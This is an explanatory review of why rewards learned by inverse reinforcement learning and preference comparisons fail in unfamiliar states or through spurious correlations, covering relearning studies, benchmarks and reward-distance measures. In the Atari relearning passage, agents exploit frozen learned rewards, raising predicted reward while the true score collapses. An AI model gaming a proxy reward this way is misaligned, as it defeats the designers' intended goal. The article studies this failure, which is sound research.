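# Why rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning fail outside their training trajectories: unfamiliar states and spurious correlations

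## What does inverse reinforcement learning learn, and what counts as failure?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The learner observes a demonstrator, often a human expert, and fits a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action according to how well it serves the demonstrator's goals. Engineers can then train a new agent to maximise that reward. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early success with a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers inferred from recorded flights how an expert operator weighed 24 features, then used the resulting reward function to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

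A reward that fits the demonstrations closely can still produce poor behaviour when the environment changes. Researchers offer two explanations. The first is that an agent trained on the reward reaches states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the learned reward is more or less arbitrary. The second is that the reward depends on a feature that accompanied success in the demonstrations but did not cause it. Judging either explanation requires definitions, especially because the literature uses "performance" for at least three different quantities.

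### Rewards, returns and regret

IRL uses the terms of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designer supplies the reward and the agent learns the behaviour. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (for a car, say, its position and speed and those of the traffic around it), a set of actions, and transition dynamics T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function R(s,a) and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

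A policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 received three steps from now adds 0.729 to the return. The value V(π) is the average return of policy π, and an optimal policy π\* has the highest possible value.

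The true reward is the one the demonstrator is pursuing. In an experiment, the experimenter knows it but the learner does not. The learned reward is the function the learner fits to the data. Regret is the true reward lost by following a policy π instead of the best policy π\*, written V(π\*) − V(π). Because regret depends only on the true reward, an agent can score very well on the learned reward and still have very high regret.

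Many IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ. Each φ measures one aspect of the situation, such as the distance to the car in front, and each weight w sets how much that aspect raises or lowers the reward. Learning the reward then means finding the weights. Other methods use a neural network instead of the sum, so the designer does not have to choose the features but gives up control over which ones the reward uses.

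### Working backwards from behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave inverse reinforcement learning its early standard treatment in 2000. The learner receives a Markov decision process without its reward, plus either the demonstrator's whole policy or a set of recorded trajectories, and must return the reward function that best explains them. Which reward explains them best depends on how the demonstrator's goals are assumed to produce its behaviour. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists three standard assumptions: the demonstrator acts optimally; it is "Boltzmann-rational", choosing better actions exponentially more often than worse ones; or it follows a maximum-entropy model, in which behaviour is as random as the data permit. All three essentially treat the demonstrator as optimal with some noise.

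Ng and Russell also noticed that the answer is never unique. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. According to Arora and Doshi, Ng and Russell used a linear program to choose among the rewards consistent with the policy. It maximizes the gap between the best action and the second best, and also favors small reward values. Pieter Abbeel and Ng later dropped the requirement for a full policy. Their methods adjust the reward weights until the learner's policy accumulates the same feature totals as the demonstrations, but they warned that matching these totals need not recover an accurate reward. The reward selected by any of these methods depends on the selection rule as well as the demonstrator. This matters little until the agent reaches states the demonstrator did not visit.

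Instead of inferring a reward, the learner could copy the expert's actions. This approach, called behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the 1980s, showed its weakness. The human drivers who supplied the data stayed on the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back onto it after drifting off. Russell argued for learning rewards because they should remain valid after changes that make a policy fail. If the road becomes slippery, the old steering commands are wrong, but the goal of arriving unharmed is the same, and the agent can use it to plan new actions.

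That argument is sound for the true reward, but it may not hold for a learned one. Arora and Doshi suggest that when the new environment contains additional states, the learned reward probably just needs extending to them. The whole difficulty is deciding what reward to assign to those states.

A third approach, preference-based reward learning, has people watch two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The learner then fits a reward that scores the preferred clips higher. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) contrasts this approach with IRL, which looks for a reward that makes observed behaviour optimal. Because the comparisons can include bad trajectories, they can contain information that expert demonstrations lack.

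Some influential methods combine demonstrations with comparisons. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, learns from complete demonstrations of varying quality, ranked from worst to best. The paper's title places it within IRL, but the training signal is a set of comparisons. Much of the experimental evidence on how learned rewards generalise comes from T-REX and related methods, so much of what follows concerns ranked or compared trajectories rather than demonstrations alone. Results for one kind of data may not hold for the other, because a ranking that includes failed attempts may determine the reward of states that an expert would never visit.

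### Three things called performance

When a paper reports that its learned reward performs well, it may be referring to one of three measures. The first is fit to the training trajectories, meaning that the demonstrated actions are near-optimal under the learned reward or that the learned reward puts the ranked trajectories in the right order. The second is fit to held-out trajectories, which the experimenters gathered in the same way but kept from the learner. The third is the true return of a policy trained on the learned reward and then run in a new setting.

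A good fit to held-out recordings is evidence only that the learner has not memorised its examples. The held-out recordings come from the same demonstrators in the same environments as the training set, so they miss the same situations and contain the same coincidental correlations. If every driver in the training set stayed on the road, so did every driver in the test set. Training a policy on the learned reward adds another problem, because the algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, however far it is from the recordings.

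In practice, a learned reward can reach minimal test error and still yield a poor policy when an agent optimises it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He, Erickson and colleagues, 2022) examines three benchmark domains where this happens with rewards learned from preferences. *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* (Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, 2020), a less formal study from the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers, applied T-REX to four video games with procedurally generated levels. The team collected 2,000 demonstrations per game and held back 500 for testing. The learned rewards showed decent accuracy at telling which of two snippets came from the better trajectory, but new policies trained on those rewards did very badly.

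The team plotted the predicted reward over time and found that it started negative and rose as the episode went on. A reward that simply rises with elapsed time can rank demonstrations tolerably well if better players tend to last longer, but it gives an agent almost no guidance about what to do. The write-up is unfinished and the team was still checking its code for errors, so this result illustrates the gap that can exist between ranking demonstrations and guiding an agent, but not the size of that gap.

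Relearning is a stricter version of the last test. Researchers freeze the learned reward, discard the old policy and use the reward to train a new one from scratch. If the reward captures the task, the new policy should also perform well. Many reward-learning systems train the reward and a policy together, using each to improve the other, and researchers then report how well that policy did. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this evaluation can miss a serious fault in the reward, its inability to train a new policy.

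Comparing the learned reward with the true one, number by number, would be a more direct check, but it is a poor guide to the policy that the reward produces. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, while a small error in one crucial state can make it much worse. Michaud and colleagues studied a small grid where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. They fitted a reward function directly to the true reward values, which is easier than inferring them from behaviour. The fitted function gave roughly 1 whenever no goal block was visible, rather than detecting that the agent had reached the goal. In that grid, the block is out of view only when the agent is standing on it.

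They then placed goals in both corners, so that one block always remained in view. The learned reward was now about 0 on arrival at a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. It had failed by any numerical comparison, but policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because arriving still scored slightly better than not arriving. Michaud and colleagues also consider a hypothetical grid containing an object that deletes all goal blocks on contact. This reward would send the agent straight to that object, for a true return of zero.

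Regret avoids both errors because it depends only on the value of the resulting behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) measures it in each test domain using 100 random combinations of transition dynamics and discount factor. For each combination, the procedure computes one policy that is optimal for the true reward and another that is optimal for the learned reward, then evaluates both by the true reward. It averages the second policy's shortfall, as a fraction of the best achievable value, across the combinations.

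Measuring regret requires knowing the true reward, so experimenters work mostly in games and simulations where they wrote the reward themselves. The people who most need reward learning, however, cannot write down the true reward.

Reinforcement learning is unreliable, so high regret can also result from failed training on an adequate reward. Training a second policy with the same algorithm on the true reward gives a baseline. In a clear case of reward failure, the learned reward fits its own data and usually held-out data too, a policy optimised for it in a new setting has high regret, and a policy trained on the true reward in that setting does well. The new setting may differ in layout, objects, starting states or dynamics, but the true reward stays fixed, which excludes cases where the demonstrator's wishes have changed.

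### The two proposed causes

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, states the two-cause explanation most explicitly. One cause is that the learned reward encodes a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and success that holds in the training data but is not why the behaviour is good. For example, if someone shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from things that water damages.

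On their account, the other failure can occur even if the robot has learned the right preference for everything it saw. A reward fitted to demonstrations of packing a paintbrush may give an arbitrary score to a state that contains modelling clay, although both are art supplies and the user would want both in the bag. This is the problem of unfamiliar states, which are so unlike the training data that the data do not determine their reward.

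Both problems were known before 2026, and Amin and colleagues cite earlier work on each. *BC-IRL* (2023) argues that common IRL methods give high reward only close to the demonstrated states, so a new agent in other states gets no useful signal. Michaud and colleagues illustrate spurious features with a learner that observes human drivers and rewards braking when the brake light on the dashboard is on. The light is on whenever the drivers brake correctly, but it doesn't explain why they brake.

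Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, trace the same fault in IRL to scarce demonstrations from mixed sources. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes it in rewards learned from preference comparisons, where a reward that relies on colour may score a small red box higher than the large blue one the person wanted.

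Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's workshop paper *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (2023) describes a similar but not identical pair of limitations of IRL: demonstrations may cover only some of the states, and many reward functions may be consistent with them. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has recordings of drivers who stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The recordings fit a reward for stopping for pedestrians regardless of dogs, only for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The intended reward is "pedestrians or dogs", and a car that learned "pedestrians with dogs" may not brake for a dog on its own.

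The first limitation roughly matches the problem of unfamiliar states. The second, ambiguity, is broader than spurious correlation because it covers every way in which several rewards can fit the same behaviour. Some of these are harmless, such as doubling every reward value. A spurious correlation is a form of ambiguity in which two features coincide in the data and the learner assigns reward to the wrong one.

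### A robot in a row of cells

A toy case small enough to work by hand will help distinguish the mechanisms. It is based on CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* describes. Every level has a single coin at its far end, and obstacles along the way kill the agent. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

Shrink this to seven cells in a row, with a robot in the middle one. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right, and the run stops when it reaches either end. There is no discounting. In every demonstration the coin lies in the right-hand end cell, the demonstrator walks three steps to the right and picks it up, and no cell is hazardous. The learner fits a linear reward,

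R = w₁·coin + w₂·right-end + w₃·hazard,

in which each feature equals 1 if the robot has just entered a cell of that kind and 0 otherwise. The true weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and w₃ = −1. The demonstrator wants the coin, would avoid a hazard, and has no interest in the right-hand end as such.

Two test settings each change one thing from the demonstrations. In the moved-coin test, the coin is in the left end cell and there is still no hazard, so a robot that still walks right does not get the coin. In the hazard test, the coin is back on the right, but the left end cell is a hazard, a kind of cell that never appears in the training trajectories.

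## How much worse do learned rewards perform away from the training trajectories?

In the seven-cell corridor, a learner could fit every demonstration by putting all the weight on the right-hand end (w₂ = 1, the other weights 0). A robot trained on that reward collects nothing in the moved-coin test, where the best policy collects 1. In larger environments, measured losses range from none to nearly all of the return, depending on the task and on what the experimenters changed. Some experimenters keep the environment and train a new agent on the frozen reward, because a beginner passes through states that a competent agent no longer visits. Others keep the goal and change the surroundings.

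### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) includes an early relearning test. The researchers trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. A neural network took the screen as input and output a reward. It learned from labelled pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program with access to the true score supplied the labels.

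A full run used 6,800 labels and 50 million agent steps, and the reward and the agent trained together throughout. The agent played for a while, the program labelled clips of its recent play, the reward network trained on the labels, and the agent continued training with the new reward. Expert demonstrations gave the agent a starting policy. In some runs they also supplied extra comparisons, in which the expert's clip was always labelled as better.

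Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward network from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had the complete reward from the start, it didn't do significantly better in any game than the agent trained alongside the reward. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

In the training curves, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the new agents had found behaviour that the frozen network overvalued. Joint training had corrected such errors soon after the agent began to exploit them, because the labeller saw clips of the behaviour and preferred the alternatives.

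Poor reinforcement learning cannot explain this result, since the agents did raise the learned reward. The games were not too hard for them either, since the same type of agent, trained on the true score, reached about 106,000 points in Hero, 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge and 42,500 in Private Eye.

Still, three failures in nine games is a poor guide to how often relearning fails in general, since Ibarz and colleagues had added those three games because they are hard to explore. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so many pairs of clips show no scoring and their labels carry little information.

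McKinney and colleagues made relearning the subject of a whole paper. They call the policy trained alongside the reward the sampler, because it generates the clips, and the fresh policy the relearner. All their labels are synthetic and follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

e^R(1) / (e^R(1) + e^R(2)),

where R(1) and R(2) are the clips' total true rewards. A clip that is one point better wins about 73% of the time.

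Their continuous-control task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for forward speed and loses a little for effort. Each reward network learned from 2,000 comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. The experimenters varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

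More training improved the policy trained alongside the reward (the sampler) but made the learned reward worse at training new agents from scratch. Choosing rewards by the sampler's return would therefore have favored those least able to train a new agent.

McKinney and colleagues think the clips are the cause. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, the clips were concentrated at high true reward, while those in a dataset from a 1-million-step run covered the whole scale more evenly. An untrained agent needs a reward that separates bad running from slightly less bad running, and comparisons between good runs provide little information about that difference. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. Longer training may also change the clips in ways other than quality, and the experiment did not test whether rebalancing a dataset would restore relearning performance.

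The effect also did not appear in a 10-by-10 gridworld where the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a corner. The relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and training the samplers longer did not hurt the relearners' performance. The authors suggest that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether, which would rule out a gradual decline.

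The failure is clearest in a larger grid of 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a two-cell gap divides the grid into an inner and an outer room, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. For this grid, McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of training the relearners by trial and error, so a bad result must come from the reward.

With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was instead the average of five networks, each trained on a resampled set of comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same under both designs.

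The samplers had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the clips showed little of the outer one. Single networks assigned spuriously high rewards to some outer cells, occasionally higher than any in the inner room. An optimal policy goes to the highest reward it can reach, so these errors can lead it to the wrong room. Averaging five networks reduces such errors because the networks rarely make the same error in the same cell.

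The near-zero returns come from this grid and can't be assumed for HalfCheetah. There, McKinney and colleagues plot the relearners' returns and describe the direction of the change but don't state its size.

Both relearning studies concern preference-based reward learning, although Ibarz and colleagues also use demonstrations. The evidence on IRL itself is more mixed. McKinney and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ni and colleagues that introduced an IRL method whose relearners matched the expert. The result comes from the method's own developers, but it shows that relearning failure isn't inevitable. *BC-IRL* reports failures of standard IRL methods while proposing its own remedy.

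### Changing the environment

A new agent in the old environment can reach every state the old agent reached, but a new environment may make some of those states unreachable and add others. IRL researchers have often tested learned rewards in new environments by altering a standard simulation. Fu, Luo and Levine, for example, took demonstrations from a four-legged simulated ant and tested the learned reward on an ant with two legs disabled. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, object that the goal in such tests is usually just to run forward, so a learner has few ways to misinterpret it.

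MAGICAL has eight tasks with less obvious goals. A robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace containing coloured blocks and goal regions. It may have to push all the blocks of one colour into a region, or find a block that duplicates another. Every demonstration of a task starts from the same arrangement, which the benchmark calls the demonstration variant. The test variants then change one aspect at a time:

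- Jitter moves the robot and objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout places them at random.
- Colour and Shape reassign those properties.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their shape, colour and position.
- Dynamics slightly alters friction and motor strength.
- A final variant applies every change that the task allows.

A score of 1 means perfect performance, and 0 is what a robot would score by doing nothing. The experimenters did five training runs per task, each with ten demonstrations, and tested each resulting policy 100 times on every variant.

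Their main imitation method was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to produce behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. Averaged over the eight tasks, GAIL scored 0.72 on the demonstration variant, 0.69 on Jitter, 0.60 on Shape, 0.27 on Colour and 0.22 on Layout. Behaviour cloning followed a similar pattern, falling from 0.64 on the demonstration variant to 0.39 on Colour and 0.14 on Layout.

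These averages include tasks that GAIL barely learned in the first place, such as sorting blocks by colour, where it scored 0.12 on the demonstration variant. The five tasks it did learn show the drop more clearly:

| Task | Demonstration | Jitter | Dynamics | Shape | Colour | Layout | CountPlus | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to the far corner | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 | – | – | 0.65 |
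| Drive into a goal region | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.40 | 0.71 | – | 0.29 |
| Push matching blocks into a region | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Find a duplicate block | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Push out the odd-coloured block | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The policies mostly still worked with small displacements, new shapes and slightly different physics, but often failed when objects changed colour or moved a long way. On the odd-coloured-block task, the robot drove forward in much the same arc wherever it started. Some policies froze or set off in the wrong direction when an object had an unfamiliar colour.

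The camera view partly determined which changes lowered performance. In the task of driving into a goal region, the policy with a view centred on the robot scored 0.71 on the Layout variant and 0.40 on the Colour variant, while the policy with a fixed view of the workspace scored 0.08 and 0.95. Both scored 1.00 on the demonstration variant, so no one could tell from that score which change, position or colour, would make a policy fail.

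These results may look like a test of learned rewards, because GAIL contains something like one. Its second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state and action came from the learner rather than the demonstrator, and the learner receives −log D(s,a) as its reward. Ibarz and colleagues call GAIL a form of IRL.

But the discriminator's output, D, describes the difference between the demonstrator and the current learner. If the learner takes an action in some state three times as often as the demonstrator, the best estimate of D is 3/4 and the reward is 0.29. If the two take it equally often, D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69. If imitation succeeds completely, an ideal discriminator gives 1/2 for everything the demonstrator does, so all of it earns the same reward and a new agent could not learn the task from that reward.

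Toyer and colleagues also ran the policies from the demonstration variant unchanged in the test variants, instead of training new ones there. Their scores therefore show how badly imitation can transfer, but not whether a reward learned from the same demonstrations would have transferred better. Russell argues for IRL on the grounds that rewards should transfer better than policies.

The benchmark paper includes one method closer to IRL proper, a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, or apprenticeship learning. On the task of driving into a goal region, it scored 0.51 on the demonstration variant, 0.22 on Layout, 0.21 on Colour and 0.09 with all changes combined. A preliminary round of three shorter runs gave 0.33, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05.

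These figures say little about transfer. The five main runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.42 on the demonstration variant, and on the other seven tasks the method scored 0.00 or 0.01 even there. (The paper's text names the corner-pushing task as the one exception, but its results give 0.00 for that task, so the name is probably a slip.)

Toyer and colleagues suspect that the features are the cause. The features came from a network trained to compress and reconstruct images from the demonstrations, and on some tasks the network could not correctly reconstruct states far from the demonstrations. A linear reward built on such features would be unreliable in those states, whatever weights the learner chose.

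### How the choice of measure can hide the drop

Several common measures would have missed most of these failures. Held-out accuracy, the best known, predicted the trained policy's performance poorly in the studies by Makiievskyi and colleagues and by Tien and colleagues. Prediction error was also unreliable in the Atari experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward network's error was fairly close to the lowest possible value, yet new agents exploited the frozen rewards. In Enduro, a racing game, the error was more than four times the minimum, but the agent still learned to play well. The network had missed many one-point differences between similar clips but had detected the important events, such as crashes.

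Correlation with the true reward is a more direct measure, but it depends on which states the experimenter tests. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, using the policy from a successful run. With synthetic labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. But the plots cover only states that the trained agent visits, so they leave out those a new agent would reach by discovering a loophole. The agreement was also weaker over short stretches, and Ibarz and colleagues note that an agent can exploit badly timed rewards even when the totals are right.

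Return in the training environment has a different weakness as a measure, because it can be perfect even when the learned reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and gets a perfect return. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

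Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, studied three simulated robot problems: navigating near people, driving, and serving drinks with a robot arm. For each problem, they drew 100 random weight vectors for a linear reward, picked some of them as the user's true weights, and treated the whole set as estimates. They then computed the best trajectory for each estimate in one training environment and several test environments, and measured what fraction of the user's best achievable reward each trajectory earned.

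The average correlation between training and test results was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. In individual cases it fell as low as −0.57, which means that the estimates that did better in training tended to do worse in the test. Wilde and Alonso-Mora call the correlations for navigation and driving weak. That is only partly right for driving, where the rank correlation averaged 0.76, so the estimates often kept their order in the new environment even when the size of the differences between them changed.

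They also prove that no matter how close to perfect an imperfect estimate scores in training, some test environment can push its share of the achievable reward arbitrarily close to zero. All the estimates used the same features as the user, so wrong weights alone can cause the problem. But the study didn't run a reward-learning algorithm. Many of the random weight vectors are worse guesses than a working algorithm would return, and the correlations don't measure how much performance such an algorithm's learned reward loses.

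Comparing weights directly does not solve the problem, because equally accurate weights can earn different rewards. In one of Wilde and Alonso-Mora's examples, the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to these, but in one environment the first earns 98% of the best reward and the second 92%. With the goal in a different place, the second is optimal and the first is not. Across the three robot problems, the average correlation between closeness of weights and reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45.

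A more careful approach compares whole reward functions while ignoring differences that cannot affect behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) is the standard example. It ignores rescaling by a positive number and potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. When discounted rewards are summed over a long trajectory, the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so no choice of action can change it.

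EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over them. Two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. EPIC then evaluates both standard forms on transitions sampled from a coverage distribution and computes their correlation ρ. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when ρ = 1 and 1 when ρ = −1. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, rescaling a reward, adding a constant to it or shaping it changes neither the distance nor the best policy.

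The EPIC distance between two rewards depends heavily on the coverage distribution. Suppose that, in the corridor, one reward is for reaching the coin and another is for reaching the right-hand end. If the sample includes only layouts with the coin on the right, the two rewards agree on every transition and their EPIC distance is 0. Adding layouts with the coin on the left makes the distance positive. An experimenter who samples only from the training environment will therefore miss this error, as would one who tests the reward on held-out demonstrations.

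With broad coverage EPIC offers a guarantee that return in one environment cannot. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising reward B, when A is the true reward, is at most

16K‖A‖₂ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K reflects how much more often the two optimal policies make some transition than the coverage distribution includes it. The bound holds even for transition dynamics that nobody has tested, but it can be very loose. For seven states and two actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that K is at most 98. With γ = 0.9 and a distance of just 0.01, the bound would be about 157 times ‖A‖₂, too large to exclude complete failure in the corridor.

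EPIC can also overstate how bad a learned reward is. Its standard form averages over transitions that may be impossible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates the reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. In the 10-by-10 grid of McKinney and colleagues, the EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners did no worse. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that no distance between rewards can guarantee high regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so even a terrible reward causes no regret.

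EPIC, like regret, needs the true reward or a good substitute. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a measure that needs only pairs of better and worse trajectories and is also meant to avoid relearning, which is unreliable and takes a lot of computation. The method starts with a policy that imitates the worse trajectories and improves it in steps until it resembles the source of the better ones, which the paper assumes is an optimal expert. This produces a series of policies in a known order of quality. The measure, called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, is the rank correlation between that order and the candidate reward's ranking of the same policies.

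Wang and colleagues tested the measure on five rewards for a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The true reward scored 0.98, and so did a version with potential shaping. Adding a small bonus for visiting an irrelevant cell lowered the score to 0.64, a large bonus lowered it to 0.48, and a constant reward scored −0.94. An older measure, which checks only whether a reward agrees with the pairwise preferences, gave 1.00 to the first four, even though the large bonus creates a strong incentive to do the wrong thing. The results on HalfCheetah followed the same pattern.

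The experimenters built these rewards by hand instead of learning them from data, and ranked them by how they had altered them. The scores therefore do not show how well the coefficient would predict regret for a reward learned by IRL. The method also needs an accurate estimate of the expert's values, which is hard to get from a small dataset. Wang and colleagues caution that a high score validates a reward only within the region that the supplied trajectories cover.

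## Why is the reward of an unfamiliar state unknown?

A learned reward function returns a number for every state, including states far from any training trajectory. We can find out where that number comes from by following an IRL algorithm through its updates. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the most popular family of these algorithms in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they modeled the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and inferred how much the drivers disliked each one.

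### How maximum-entropy IRL sets its weights

The method assumes a linear reward. Adding up each feature along a path τ gives the path's feature counts f(τ), and multiplying each count by its weight and summing gives the path's total reward, w·f(τ). Many probability distributions over paths match the drivers' average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which has no preferences between paths beyond those that matching the counts requires. In a deterministic environment, it gives path τ the probability

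P(τ) = e^(w·f(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(w·f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

Learning then means finding the weights that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The logarithm of one demonstration's probability is w·f(τ) − log Z. If we raise the weight of feature k slightly, w·f(τ) grows at the rate fₖ(τ), the number of times the feature occurs on the demonstrated path. Meanwhile log Z grows at the rate

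(1/Z) × Σ e^(w·f(τ′)) fₖ(τ′) = Σ P(τ′) fₖ(τ′),

which is the average count of feature k on the paths that the current weights predict. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the gradient for weight k:

(count of feature k in the demonstrations) − (expected count of feature k under the current policy).

The algorithm starts with initial weights and computes the policy they imply. It then subtracts the policy's expected feature counts from the feature counts in the demonstrations, changes each weight in proportion to the difference, and repeats. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the same gradient for environments with random transitions.

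For simplicity, suppose the learner in the seven-cell corridor considers only two paths, straight left and straight right. (Ziebart and colleagues also restricted their taxi model to a class of reasonably good paths, to save computation.) With all weights at 0, each path has probability 1/2. The demonstrator always walks right and picks up the coin, so the demonstrated counts are 1 for the coin, 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for the hazard. The expected counts are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The gradient is the demonstrated counts minus the expected counts, or (1/2, 1/2, 0).

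If the learner adds the gradient to the weights, they become (0.5, 0.5, 0). The path to the right now has probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the next gradient is (0.27, 0.27, 0). The weights for the coin and the right-hand end increase by the same amount at each step because the two always appear together in the data. No demonstration includes a hazard, and neither does any path that the current policy could take, so the hazard weight's gradient is 0 − 0 at every step and the weight stays at 0.

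### Where an unused weight ends up

Without a gradient, the hazard weight stays at its initial value. If it had started at 5, it would still be 5 after training, and the reward would fit the demonstrations just as well. Most learners also include regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which would pull the 5 down to 0 without any evidence about hazards. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning in Bayesian terms, as a search for the most probable weights given the data and a prior. The penalty on large weights acts as the prior, and it alone determines the hazard weight because the data contain no information about it.

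If the demonstrator could have reached a hazard during training, avoiding it would have been evidence about its reward. Suppose the left-hand end had been a hazard in every demonstration. At the start of training, the policy would enter it half the time and the demonstrator would never enter it, so the gradient for the hazard's weight would be 0 − 1/2 and the weight would fall. Even so, the demonstrations would give little information about how bad the hazard is. If the coin is worth 1, the model predicts that fewer than one walk in 50,000 goes left, whether the hazard's weight is −10 or −100.

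The gradient is also 0 for a feature that occurs equally often on every path, however much the demonstrator cares about it. A final weight of 0 can therefore mean that the demonstrator is indifferent to a feature, or that no choice in the demonstrations depended on it. The agent that later maximises the reward cannot distinguish the two cases. Bayesian IRL would preserve the distinction by returning a probability distribution over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. The hazard weight would then remain as uncertain as it was at the start. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

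*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations the feasible set. Some methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and deploy the corresponding policy. Others minimise the expected loss under a prior over rewards, but the paper argues that the most popular prior is biased in which policies it allows the expert to demonstrate. With either kind of method, the reward's weight on the hazard comes from the algorithm's designer, not the demonstrator.

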